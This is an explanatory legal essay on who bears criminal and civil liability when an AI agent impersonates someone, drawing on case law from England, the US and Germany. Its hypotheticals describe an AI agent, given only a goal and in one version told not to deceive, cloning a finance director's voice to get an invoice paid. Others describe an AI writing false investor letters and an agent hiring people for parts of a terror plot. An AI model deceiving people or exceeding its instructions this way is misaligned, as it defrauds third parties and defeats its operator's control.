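# Who is responsible when an AI agent impersonates someone: criminal and civil law

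## How law assigns blame, and what an AI agent changes

A person can commit a wrong through someone who does not know what is happening. If a poisoner has an unsuspecting servant deliver the cup, courts convict the poisoner and not the servant, whom criminal lawyers call an innocent agent. The old rules for such cases have a new use with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a phone line, with little human input. Along the way, an AI agent can produce impersonation content, which is text, audio, images or video that falsely appears to come from a real person or to show one. A human may have asked for the impersonation, or may have asked for something else, such as more sales or a paid bill, which the AI agent then used impersonation to achieve.

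In law, an agent is a person who has authority to act for someone else, called the principal. For example, a buyer who signs contracts for a shop is the shop's agent. Calling a system an "AI agent" does not make it a legal agent.

### The parts of a crime

For most crimes, a prosecutor has to prove a wrongful act (*actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). The act is often obvious, but cases where someone failed to act are harder. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for US states to adapt, a person who merely fails to act commits an offence only if the law defining that offence makes the omission sufficient or another law imposes a duty to act.

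Mens rea comes in degrees. A builder who throws bricks off a roof into the street acts with intention if he is aiming at somebody. He acts with knowledge if he only wants to get rid of the bricks but is practically certain that one will hit a person in the crowd below. He is reckless if he realises that somebody might be walking past and unreasonably throws them anyway. He is negligent if the risk never occurs to him but would have occurred to any sensible builder. If the offence is one of strict liability, he is guilty when a brick hits someone, whatever he was thinking.

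The *Model Penal Code* uses four mental states, which Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks from most to least blameworthy: purpose (the code's word for intention), knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The code was drafted so that legislatures would use only these terms and give up older ones such as "maliciously", which had no fixed meaning. In New Hampshire, one state that uses the four terms, the General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* requires one of these mental states for a murder, felony or misdemeanour, but not for a lesser breach called a "violation".

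Proof of a higher level of fault normally covers a lower one. Where an Australian federal offence requires recklessness, proof of intention or knowledge is also enough, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions*. Proof of a lower level does not cover a higher one, and Crimeline's *Atta-Dankwa*, a note on a 2018 English appeal, describes a trial that went wrong on this point. The defendant had driven her car at another woman, and the jury asked about a count that required intent. Through what the appeal court described as a collective muddle, the judge answered with the test for recklessness, which was whether she knew of a risk of injury and unreasonably took it.

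Recklessness is probably the level of fault that matters most for AI agents, because a person who sets one running may not know what it will do next but may well know what it could do. The Australian federal test requires awareness of a "substantial" risk that it is unjustifiable to take. English law sets no minimum size of risk. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness* notes that, since at least 2003, English law has instead limited recklessness by asking whether taking the risk was reasonable. If someone knew of a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI agent would deceive a stranger, lawyers in an Australian federal case would argue over whether that risk was substantial, while lawyers in an English case would skip that question and argue over whether taking the risk was reasonable.

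Two American prosecutions suggest roughly how much warning a defendant needs. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioners' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, discusses both. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives knew of the design flaw and disregarded it to save money, but the jury acquitted. In California, Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of her apartment building. She had been warned repeatedly, there had been about thirty earlier incidents, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to control the dogs. A jury convicted her on every count, including second-degree murder. After a dispute over the murder charge, the state's Supreme Court held that malice required awareness of conduct "that endangers the life of another—no more,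 and no less." Knoller had been warned about two particular dogs that she owned and lived with, which may explain much of the difference between the verdicts. US prosecutors can also establish a guilty mind through wilful blindness, where a defendant deliberately avoids learning the facts that would make the conduct unlawful.

Some crimes also require a result, such as a death, and the prosecution must then prove that the defendant caused it. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, sets out the usual test. The harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and it was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of that conduct. A defendant can argue that a later, unconnected event, called an intervening act, broke the chain of causation. If a careless driver breaks a pedestrian's leg and the pedestrian then dies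 in a hospital fire, a court would be unlikely to blame the driver for the death, even though the pedestrian would not have been in the hospital but for the driving.

### How a civil claim differs

The victim of a crime can often sue over the same events. The state prosecutes to punish conduct that society thinks blameworthy, and the sentence may be a fine or prison. A claimant sues to recover a loss or stop a wrong, so the judge orders the defendant to pay damages, return money, or not repeat the conduct. The criminal standard of proof is beyond reasonable doubt, while the civil standard is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. A jury may therefore acquit someone whom a civil judge finds liable on the same evidence.

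Many civil claims don't require a guilty mind. In negligence, the claimant shows that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person, and so caused the harm. But a few civil claims are closer to criminal law because they depend on the defendant's state of mind. In deceit, the civil counterpart of fraud, the defendant must have known that a statement was false or not cared whether it was true.

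The Law Commission considers how negligence would apply to a hypothetical cleaning robot that injures a baby, even though its makers tested it thoroughly and designed it to avoid hurting people. Nobody can find out why it did so. It may have mistaken the child for rubbish, or worked out that the house would stay cleaner without one. Arguing that the injury was unforeseeable is a weaker defence than it looks, because the exact mechanism need not be foreseeable, even a very small risk can be, and a robot that shares a floor with an infant could obviously hurt it somehow. As the Law Commission puts it, "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected." The makers' better defence is that they took every reasonable precaution and so breached no duty. If that succeeds, the family may recover nothing in negligence. Philosophers and lawyers use the term "responsibility gap" for harms like this, where no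 person meets the conditions for blame or liability.

### From an instruction to a cloned voice

The Law Commission gives the example of a person who asks an AI agent to arrange a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into smaller tasks. It picks a destination, compares hotels against the budget, books the flights through a web browser and saves the boarding passes.

An AI agent given a list of unpaid invoices might sort the debts by size and send reminders. If the reminders fail, it might look for the employee who can release the money, then for that employee's boss, and find a video of the boss speaking at a conference. It could pass the audio to a voice-cloning tool, which can read any script in a recorded person's voice. It could then write a script, call the employee in the boss's voice and mark the invoice as paid. The human would have typed one line at the start. No human would have chosen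 the boss, the recording or the words, and perhaps no human would have seen them until afterwards.

The hard part of such a case is mens rea, the mental element of the offence. The Law Commission discusses a similar offence, section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which makes it a crime to make a false statement, knowingly or recklessly, in order to induce someone into certain financial agreements. Suppose a company lets an AI system write to its investors, the system learns that false claims sell better, and no employee reads the letters. The AI system's own "knowledge" does not count, and a company is generally guilty only if a court can attribute to it the act and state of mind of a relevant person. If nobody read the letters, the prosecution cannot prove knowledge. Recklessness requires that the company was aware of the risk of false statements and took it unreasonably. The Law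 Commission thinks this may also be difficult to prove, because the company knew that letters were going out but not what any particular one contained, and a well-tested system may have made the risk look remote. The more often AI systems of a given kind deceive people in public view, the harder it becomes for anyone deploying one to call the risk remote.

The developer trains the model, the operator sets up and runs the AI agent or the service built on it, and the user gives the agent instructions. One person may fill more than one of these roles, but the chain is often longer. The Law Commission also counts those who collect the training data, adapt the model to a task, write the surrounding software and monitor the result, possibly each in a different country. Evidence gets harder to find along the chain, because the workings of a model may be a trade secret and even its makers often cannot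 explain why it produced a given output. A victim may therefore need expensive experts just to show what went wrong.

Distance from the harm tends to protect developers, at least in criminal law. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors declined to charge the company or its engineers and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. A developer could instead be charged with helping a user commit a crime, but Just Security explains that US prosecutors must show that the helper wanted the crime to succeed. In 2014 they charged FedEx with drug offences for carrying parcels for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings, but dropped the case four days into the trial. They had more success against the managers of Backpage, a website for prostitution advertisements, whose staff had rewritten the advertisements and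 coached customers on getting past the site's own moderators. On its face, a general-purpose AI model is closer to FedEx than to Backpage, because its developer sells the same service to everyone rather than tailoring it to criminals.

### Why the AI agent itself does not answer

Nobody can sue or prosecute the AI agent. Legal systems decide who has legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties, and they have granted it to companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand. No legal system has yet granted it to an AI agent in a way that would let the agent answer for its own wrongs. Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for a robot called Sophia in 2017, which some commentators saw as publicity. The European Parliament raised the possibility of a legal status for robots the same year but took no further steps.

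The argument for personhood is mostly one of convenience. When no human is liable, an AI system could be, and victims could claim against funds it held. The Law Commission doubts that any current system is advanced enough, and notes the risk that AI systems would shield the people who profit from them. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, adds that nobody knows whether a fine or the threat of being switched off would deter an AI system as punishment deters a person. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank raises an economic objection in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). Because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, an owner could split a business among many of them, each with very little money to pay a claim. Many would also run on the same model, so one defect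 could cause harm through all of them at once.

Argentina has come nearest to an exception. President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to create "non-human corporations", which AI agents could run without any shareholders. Yet even the most autonomous format requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation (Stanciuc, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, 2026). In August, after objections, the government decided to amend the part on automated companies while the Senate was debating it (El Día, *Reformar las reformas*, 2026). The bill had still not become law in late September, when experts warned that it would turn the country into a laboratory of artificial impunity (ABC Color, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026).

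Some American legislators want to rule out legal personhood for AI in advance. A Kentucky proposal, described by James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, would also stop defendants from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability. Laws that only deny personhood change little for now, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* points out, because AI systems have no legal rights or duties to lose. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI systems as persons later.

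### The debt-collection example

An invented case in three versions makes the rules easier to compare. The owner of a small firm sets up an AI agent and gives it instructions, so he is both operator and user. The agent runs on a model that a large AI company trained, and that company is the developer. The owner tells the agent to get the firm's overdue invoices paid. It clones the voice of a finance director at a customer that owes the firm money, and phones a clerk in her accounts office. The clerk believes the finance director is calling and pays 40,000 pounds. Only the owner's part in the call changes between versions.

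In version A he ordered the imitation. He told the AI agent whose voice to copy and whom to ring.

In version B he gave the AI agent only the goal. But some weeks earlier he had read its logs, seen that it had impersonated someone on a previous call, and let it keep running.

In version C he also gave the AI agent only the goal, and he added an instruction not to deceive anyone. As far as he knew, the agent had never done anything like this before, and he had no warning that it would.

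## Crimes committed through an innocent person, 1570s to today

Innocent agency is the oldest rule that could make the owner in the debt-collection example criminally liable. It applies when someone with the state of mind a crime requires gets another person to carry out the conduct, and that other person lacks the required state of mind or is too young or too mentally ill to be responsible. For example, a poisoner can be convicted without the servant who unknowingly carried the cup being guilty. Courts treat the person who used the other as the one who committed the crime. In criminal law, this person is the "principal offender", a term unrelated to the principal for whom a legal agent acts.

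The Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007) gives the example of a man who asks somebody to deliver a package that, unknown to the carrier, contains a bomb. If the bomb kills the recipient, the sender is guilty of murder as if he had delivered it himself. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams's description of the rule, under which "the physical actor is treated as a puppet".

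Courts needed the rule because an accessory, someone who helps or encourages a crime, normally shares the guilt of the person who commits it. If that person committed no crime, there is no guilt to share. The Law Commission imagines a man who hands a loaded gun to a nine-year-old, knowing that the child wants to hurt someone. In England a child under ten cannot commit a crime. It also imagines a man who sends a friend to collect something from a house after lying that the householder has agreed. The friend is not guilty of burglary because he thinks he has permission. Without innocent agency or something like it, nobody would be guilty of the shooting or the burglary.

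### From a poisoned apple to false invoices

John Saunders wanted to kill his wife so that he could marry another woman. Alexander Archer advised him and got him the poison, which Saunders gave to his wife in a roasted apple. She ate a little and handed the rest to their three-year-old daughter. Saunders protested weakly but let the child eat it rather than give himself away, and she died. In the 1570s, judges held that Saunders had murdered his daughter, although he had not set out to harm her and her mother had given her the apple, because he had used the poison intending to kill and it had killed someone. They held that Archer was not an accessory to the daughter's murder, because he had agreed only to the wife's death.

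Later writers cite *Saunders and Archer* for innocent agency, although Saunders never chose his wife to carry poison to anyone. The ruling on Archer is at least as relevant to AI agents. Under that ruling, someone who helps with a plan is not automatically responsible for a different crime that results from it.

Catherine Michael, the defendant in *R v Michael* (1840), wanted her baby dead. She gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium medicine, and told her to give the baby a teaspoonful every night. The nurse thought the baby needed no medicine and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. Some days later the nurse's five-year-old son gave the baby a large dose, and the baby died. The judges upheld Michael's murder conviction. The boy did not know what he was doing, so in law it was as if Michael had given the poison with her own hand.

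Michael was guilty even though the person who carried out her plan was not the one she had picked. The Law Commission would keep that result. In one of its examples, a man writes to his nine-year-old nephew, promising presents if he burns down a cricket pavilion. The nephew shows the letter to his younger brother, who lights the fire. The uncle is guilty of arson because he meant a child to do it and a child did. In another example, a man asks a boy to steal his grandmother's video recorder. The boy can't find one and takes a radio, and the man is still guilty of theft. If the boy had instead set fire to the house in annoyance, the man would not be guilty of arson, because he never intended anybody to start a fire.

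Most modern cases of this kind are about money. In *R v Stringer and Banks* (1991), employees paid false invoices out of company funds without knowing they were false. The Court of Appeal treated the employees as innocent agents and the man responsible for the invoices as the thief. In *Regina v Shuck* (1992), the defendant was a company officer whose instructions led an innocent third party to divert large sums. On appeal, the court asked whether the third party had exercised independent judgment, and approved the trial judge's plainer version, "who was calling the shots".

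That question explains why two similar frauds can end differently. The Court of Appeal's *Regina v Peter Arnold Hilton* (1997) concerned the chairman of a local care charity who owed a bank more than £125,000. He faxed letters to the charity's bank, which transferred £25,000 and £4,000 to settle his debts. One fax lacked the second signature that the bank was supposed to require, but the bank still made the transfer. John Smith, a leading scholar of theft, had argued that it was hard to see what the thief himself took in such cases, since the owner's bank moved the money. The judges replied that a fax serves the same purpose as a cheque, and that Hilton committed theft by giving the instruction that started the transfer.

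Card and Molloy (2018), in *Card, Cross & Jones Criminal Law*, describe a later case that went the other way. The defendant had sent false claim forms to a firm that ran her employer's payroll. The firm had a job of its own to do, which included checking the forms for errors before it prepared the payslips. The court held that by submitting the forms she had not treated her employer's bank account as hers, so she had not stolen from it in that way. (That does not mean she had committed no offence, only that theft was the wrong charge.)

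### Offences that only certain people can commit

Innocent agency works badly for crimes that only certain people can commit, such as bigamy, which requires the offender to be married. Suppose a bachelor falsely persuades a married man that his estranged wife has died, and the man remarries. The man is innocent because he reasonably believes that he is a widower. The Law Commission notes that the bachelor is hard to convict as the principal offender because he is not married.

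The courts met this difficulty in a rape case, *Regina v Cogan and Another*, which lawyers usually call *Cogan and Leak* (1976). Leak brought Cogan home and had him have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. Cogan claimed to believe that she did. The trial jury convicted him because the belief was unreasonable, as Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak* explains, so Krook is mistaken in writing that nobody charged him. Shortly before the appeal, the House of Lords, then the highest court, had decided that even an unreasonable belief was a defence if it was real. The Court of Appeal therefore quashed Cogan's conviction. (Parliament has since changed the law, and the belief must now be reasonable.)

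Leak's conviction stood despite Cogan's innocence. The judges said that Leak had persuaded Cogan to use his own body as the instrument for the act, and was "using him as a means to procure a criminal purpose". The House of Lords declined to hear a further appeal, according to ICLR's *R v Cogan*.

The court gave two grounds for convicting Leak. The first was innocent agency, which makes him the principal offender. Glanville Williams called that a "violent wrench of the English language", because it was Cogan who had sex with the victim, Leak's wife. The law at the time was also an obstacle, since a husband living with his wife could not be guilty of raping her. The second ground was that Leak had "procured" the act, meaning that he set out to make it happen and did. English law treats a procurer as an accessory, and on this view he can be guilty even though nobody is guilty as principal offender.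 American courts have split on a comparable question. The Law Commission cites a 1971 California decision that upheld a woman's conviction for rape after she forced her husband to carry it out, and a 1980 Virginia decision that went the other way.

In *R v Millward* (1994), the conviction rested on procuring alone. Millward had failed to maintain the coupling on a tractor, and he told an employee to use it to tow a trailer on a public road. The trailer came loose, hit a car and killed a passenger. The jury acquitted the employee, who had not known about the defect, and convicted Millward of procuring the offence of causing death by reckless driving. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. It would have been odd to call Millward the driver, but he had sent a dangerous vehicle onto the road.

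In 2007 the Law Commission proposed a simpler rule, under which a person who uses an innocent agent would be guilty as principal offender even if he did not fit the offence's description of the offender. Its separate recommendations on assisting and encouraging crime became law, according to its *Assisting and Encouraging Crime/ Participating in Crime*. Parliament has not enacted the rule on innocent agency, so English judges still rely on case law.

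This problem mostly does not arise for fraud and other offences of making false statements, because people have always made statements through letters and messengers, and a liar does not have to deliver the lie in person.

### How three codes put it

Some countries have written the idea into statute. In US federal law, under section 2(b) of title 18 of the United States Code, a person who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if he or another person performed it directly "is punishable as a principal". The words "or another", which Congress added in 1951, cover the bachelor's case, so a defendant can be guilty of causing an act he could not have committed himself if it would be an offence for somebody. An official note to the 1948 version explained that it covered a person who brings about part of an offence through "an innocent agent or instrumentality".

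Section 2.06(2)(a) of the *Model Penal Code* has a narrower rule. A defendant is responsible for another person's conduct if he has the state of mind that the offence requires and "causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct". His guilt therefore depends on his own state of mind, and the other person's matters only in showing that they are innocent. If recklessness is enough for the offence, it is also enough when he causes someone else to carry out the conduct.

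Section 25 of the German Criminal Code punishes as a perpetrator anyone who commits an offence himself "or through another". German lawyers call the second form indirect perpetration. The criminal law scholar Claus Roxin gave its best-known explanation in 1963 with the idea of control over the act (*Tatherrschaft*). On his account, the perpetrator is the central figure, who controls the course of events. He may do so by carrying out the crime himself, by sharing it with others in a common plan, or by controlling another person's will, either through force or because he knows something that person does not. Roxin's most disputed addition was that the head of an organisation can also be an indirect perpetrator if its members are interchangeable, so that if one refuses another will obey. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a version of this in 1994, when it held that East German leaders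 were indirect perpetrators of killings at the border, even though the guards who fired were also guilty.

The American and German rules both developed around cases with a human intermediary. An AI agent is not an "innocent or irresponsible person" under the *Model Penal Code*, and "another" in the German code means another human being. Section 2(b), however, requires only that the defendant caused "an act to be done", so it may cover an AI agent as written, though a prosecutor will often not need it.

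### A free and informed choice breaks the chain

Innocent agency does not apply when the person in the middle understands what they are doing and chooses to do it. The leading English case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a journal note, sets out the facts. A man asked Kennedy for something to help him sleep. Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to him. The man injected himself and soon afterwards stopped breathing.

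A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter and the Court of Appeal upheld the verdict, but the House of Lords quashed it. The Lords had to decide when a person who supplies a drug is guilty of manslaughter if the buyer freely takes it and dies. Their answer, which the Court of Appeal repeated in a 2008 judgment published by The National Archives, was "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never."

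To explain their reasoning, the Lords quoted Glanville Williams, who wrote that urging someone to do something may make them much more likely to do it, but does not cause them to do it in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil. They also quoted *Causation in the Law*, the standard philosophical work on the subject, in which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" of a second person who is not working with the first normally relieves the first of responsibility.

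If any part of that formula does not apply to the person who carried out the act, the prosecution can treat whoever sent them as the principal offender. A child is not responsible, and the servant with the poisoned cup and the postman with the bomb are not informed. If the servant learns about the poison and delivers it anyway, he becomes the murderer, and the person who sent him becomes an accessory.

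Krook shows how easily an AI agent could produce either situation. In his example, an AI agent hires people through a website for odd jobs. It asks one to buy fertiliser, another a backpack and another tickets to a sports event, all as parts of a terrorist plot. Each errand is legal, and a person who sees only one of them is an innocent agent. A person who works out the plan and carries on has made a free and informed choice, and the human who ordered the attack would then be guilty alongside that person as an accomplice.

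### Accomplices after *Jogee*

A person may be guilty as an accessory without causing the crime. Someone who hands a murderer a knife is guilty even if the murderer already had one just like it. The main limit on an accessory's liability is therefore the requirement of a guilty mind, which the UK Supreme Court made stricter in *R v Jogee* (2016).

Ameen Jogee had encouraged a friend who stabbed a man to death. The trial judge had followed a rule from a 1985 case, *Chan Wing-siu*. Under that rule, if two people committed a crime together and one of them went on to commit a further crime, the other was also guilty of it if he had foreseen that it might happen. In 2007 the Law Commission had defended the rule, citing research that groups take more risks than their members do alone. The Supreme Court held that the rule was a mistake and that an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the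 crime. A jury may treat foresight as evidence of that intention, but not as a substitute for it. The intention can be conditional, as when two burglars agree to use violence only if somebody catches them.

Krook applies the older test when an AI agent goes beyond a user's criminal instruction. Under that test, the user is guilty if he foresaw that the further crime was possible. Since *Jogee*, foresight alone has not been enough for guilt in England, even when both criminals are human.

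The accessory route also has a more basic problem with AI agents, because an accessory needs a principal offender and an AI agent cannot be one. *Cogan and Leak* and *Millward* did not require a guilty principal, but in both a human being performed the act. The rule that a person may be an accessory by failing to use a right of control has the same limit. A court applied it to convict a car owner after his car was driven dangerously with him in it. Nobody could prove whether he or his companion was driving, but he was guilty either way, since he could have stopped the companion. An owner who watches his AI agent lie on the phone resembles that car owner, except that the car certainly had a human driver.

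### Causing a step that nobody ordered

American fraud law bears on vague instructions because a defendant can "cause" a step that he neither took nor asked for. Federal mail fraud requires use of the post to carry out the fraud. In a 1917 Supreme Court case, an insurance agent gave false papers to his superintendent, who signed and posted them without knowing they were false, according to vLex's *United States v. Solomon Kenofskey*. The court held that the agent had caused the mailing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* quotes the court as giving "cause" its "well-known sense of bringing about".

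*Pereira v. United States* (1954) went further. Pereira and Brading met a wealthy widow, Gertrude Joyce. Brading posed as a rich oil man, and Pereira courted and married her, according to Quimbee's *Pereira v. United States*. She then gave Pereira a cheque for $35,000, drawn on a Los Angeles bank, supposedly to buy a hotel. He took it to a bank in El Paso, which posted it to Los Angeles for payment. Pereira may not have thought about the post, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction because a person causes the mails to be used if he knows that this will follow in the ordinary course of business, or if he could reasonably foresee it, "even though not actually intended".

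The case against Brading was weaker. The dissent in *Pereira v. United States* (Cetient) argued that no evidence showed he could reasonably have expected anyone to use the post. It also pointed out that the couple's first transaction, a $5,000 cheque that Joyce cashed at her own bank in New Mexico, involved no federal offence.

In *Pereira*, the rule about foreseeable steps applied only to the mailing, which gives federal courts power over the fraud. Both men intended the fraud itself. An owner who tells an AI agent to cheat a customer can't escape liability by saying that he never mentioned phone lines or emails. But if he never intended any cheating, a foreseeable phone call does not make up for the lack of intent.

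### Why a machine is an instrument

Traditionally, an innocent agent is a person who could have been guilty had they known more or been older, while a gun, a letter or a computer program is an instrument, and a person who uses one acts directly. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) summarises Gabriel Hallevy's theory, which applies innocent agency to AI programs on the basis that, like an innocent servant, they carry out instructions without knowing that they are doing wrong.

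In Williams's terms, an AI agent is an instrument, like a kettle. For most prosecutions it makes little difference whether a court calls it an instrument or an innocent agent, since the person behind it is the principal offender either way. But with an instrument, the prosecution need not prove that anybody in the middle was innocent. The defendant also cannot argue that the instrument made a free and informed choice, because such a choice protects the first actor only when a responsible person makes it.

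Unlike a kettle, an AI agent can pick a finance director, find a recording and write a script. Defence lawyers may therefore argue, borrowing the question from *Shuck*, that the AI agent was calling the shots. This could help them, and it would not depend on the AI agent having a will of its own, because an extraordinary event can break the chain of causation without any human choice, like the hospital fire that killed the careless driver's victim. If an AI agent did something nobody could have expected, its owner could argue that this was such an event.

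The AI agent's independence matters more in deciding what its owner knew and intended, which must still be proved under either label. Suppose a father forgets a loaded shotgun on the kitchen table, and his seven-year-old son picks it up and accidentally kills the postman. Some authority suggests that innocent agency can apply even though the father intended nothing, and the Law Commission once took that view. In 2007 it changed its mind, reasoning that nobody acts through another person without intending that person to act in some way. It would instead ask whether the father was himself guilty of manslaughter, because leaving the gun there was grossly negligent and caused the death.

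That seems the better model for a person who carelessly leaves an AI agent running. He is liable for his own carelessness if the offence can be committed carelessly, which is true of manslaughter but not of fraud.

### Applying the rules to the debt-collection example

In version A, where the owner ordered the imitation, the likely charge in England is fraud by false representation, under the Fraud Act 2006. A person commits this offence by dishonestly making a false representation, knowing that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intending to make a gain or cause a loss. The owner made the representation through the AI agent, much as he could have with a forged letter. The clerk's payment does not break the chain of causation, because she was not fully informed. The owner could argue that he was not dishonest because the customer really did owe the money, but a jury might well think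 that faking a finance director's voice is a dishonest way to collect a real debt. The political consultant behind the 2024 New Hampshire robocall that imitated President Biden also ordered the imitation.

Small departures from the owner's orders would not relieve him of liability. If the AI agent could find no recording of the finance director and copied the chief executive's voice instead, the change would be like taking a radio instead of a video recorder. If it broke into the customer's bank account instead of phoning, the owner would be closer to Archer, who had agreed to a different crime.

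Version B, where the owner had read the logs and left the AI agent running, is harder. The prosecution first has to identify something he did. He set up the AI agent before he knew of any deception, so the prosecution would probably rely on his failure to stop the agent. English law can treat such a failure as criminal. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep while smoking, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger, even if by accident, and so had to take reasonable steps to deal with it once he knew of it.

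The prosecution then has to prove a guilty mind at the time of the later call. The owner did not know about that call, but he knew that the AI agent might deceive someone to get an invoice paid. Where recklessness is enough, that knowledge is most of what the prosecution needs. For fraud, it would be evidence that he intended the AI agent to lie if necessary, just as *Jogee* treats an accomplice's foresight as evidence of intent. The words "might be untrue" in the Fraud Act also help the prosecution, although he could reply that he had no particular statement in mind. German prosecutors would have somewhat less to prove, because under German law a person can act with intent if he recognises that something may happen and accepts it. Much would depend on the logs, since a list of successful impersonations and the sums collected would be far stronger evidence against him than a single odd call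 that he took for a malfunction.

In version C the owner gave a lawful goal, forbade deception and had no warning. The Law Commission gives an almost exact human parallel, in which a father gives his six-year-old son money to buy a carton of milk and the boy takes it without paying. The father caused the boy to take the milk, and an adult who took it that way would be a thief, but the father is not guilty of theft because he was not dishonest. The owner of the AI agent is in the same position, whether a court calls the AI an innocent agent or an instrument. *Pereira* does not help the prosecution, because the phone call was not a step in a fraudulent scheme. Krook reaches the same result for a user who asks an AI agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has set up a pyramid scheme. The instruction not to deceive would be good evidence for the owner, unless the prosecution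 could show that he added it only to have it on record.

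## Answering for other people, companies and dangerous things, 1850s to 2026

The owner in version C of the debt-collection example has a good answer to a fraud charge because he had no guilty mind. That may matter less in a civil court. Under vicarious liability, judges have long made people pay for wrongs that others commit, even wrongs they neither wanted nor knew about. Most often, the wrong is one that an employee commits at work.

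The US Supreme Court stated the rule broadly in *Philadelphia and Reading Railroad Company v Derby* (1852). A railway employee ignored an order to keep a track clear, and his engine collided with a small locomotive carrying Derby, a guest of the company. The Court held the company liable despite its order. English judges reached a similar result ten years later in *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*. A bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct other buses, but one of them pulled across the path of a rival. The company was still liable because he was driving its bus on its business. If the same rule covered AI agents, the instruction not to deceive anyone would do little to protect the owner in version C.

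English judges now ask two questions, set out in the UK Supreme Court's *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023). They ask whether the wrongdoer was the defendant's employee or in a relationship akin to employment, and whether the wrong was so closely connected with the wrongdoer's authorised activities that a court can fairly treat it as done in the course of the job. The claimant had sued over a rape by Mark Sewell, an elder in her congregation. The relationship was close enough to employment because the organisation assigned elders their work and could remove them. But the claim failed because Sewell had attacked the claimant, a family friend, at his home while he was not acting as an elder. The judges added that the organisation's greater ability to pay was no reason to hold it liable.

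Two earlier rulings, in 2020, had already limited vicarious liability, which CMS's *Supreme Court rules again on boundaries of vicarious liability* calls an ever-expanding net. In one, the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online, because he was pursuing a vendetta against the company rather than doing its business. In the other, Barclays was not liable for alleged assaults by a doctor who examined its job applicants, because he was an independent contractor.

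The claim fails on the first question, although an AI agent would usually pass the second more easily than Sewell or the auditor. The agent has no private life, and if it deceives somebody to get an invoice paid, it is doing its assigned work by bad means and for the operator's benefit.

### Frauds by employees and legal agents

Some English judges once thought that an employer was liable for an employee's fraud only if the fraud was for the employer's benefit. The House of Lords rejected that limit in *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912). Emily Lloyd, a widow who owned two cottages, went to a firm of solicitors, whose managing clerk got her to sign papers that she thought would allow the firm to sell the cottages. The papers transferred the property to the clerk, who kept the proceeds. The firm's only partner did not know about the fraud or gain from it, but he had to compensate her because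 he had put the clerk in charge of this kind of work and she had dealt with the clerk on that basis.

Apparent authority, the impression a principal gives that someone may act for him, limits liability as well as creating it. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), a manager falsely told the other side in a shipping deal that his company had approved it. The House of Lords held that the company was not liable for the deceit because it had never given the impression that he could approve such a deal or announce its approval. Under English law, a victim who wants to hold an employer liable for an employee's lies therefore has to show more than that the lies were connected with the job.

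This limit causes trouble for victims of impersonation. Lloyd trusted the firm's clerk because the firm had put him in that position. In the debt-collection example, the clerk trusts the caller because she thinks he is her own finance director, but the owner never suggested that his firm's callers could speak for her finance director. An English court might therefore not hold the firm vicariously liable for deceit even if a human employee had made the call.

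### Why software does not count as an employee

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the most detailed English treatment of AI and civil liability, its legal statement on AI harms, on 7 July 2026. The Taskforce is a group of lawyers led by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), the Ministry of Justice supports the group, which aims to clarify how English law applies to new technologies. The statement covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that they will find it persuasive.

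The Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does. Vicarious liability transfers another person's liability, and an AI system has none to transfer because it is not a legal person. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that an employer may still be vicariously liable where an employee acts wrongfully while using AI. A firm could therefore be vicariously liable for a careless collections manager, but not for the AI agent that she set running.

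American law starts from a similar position. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that the American Law Institute publishes and courts often follow, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program cannot be a legal agent, and if it malfunctions unexpectedly, its user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty tool. As with an instrument in criminal law, the user cannot claim that the tool acted instead of him, but the tool has no knowledge or intention that a court could attribute to him.

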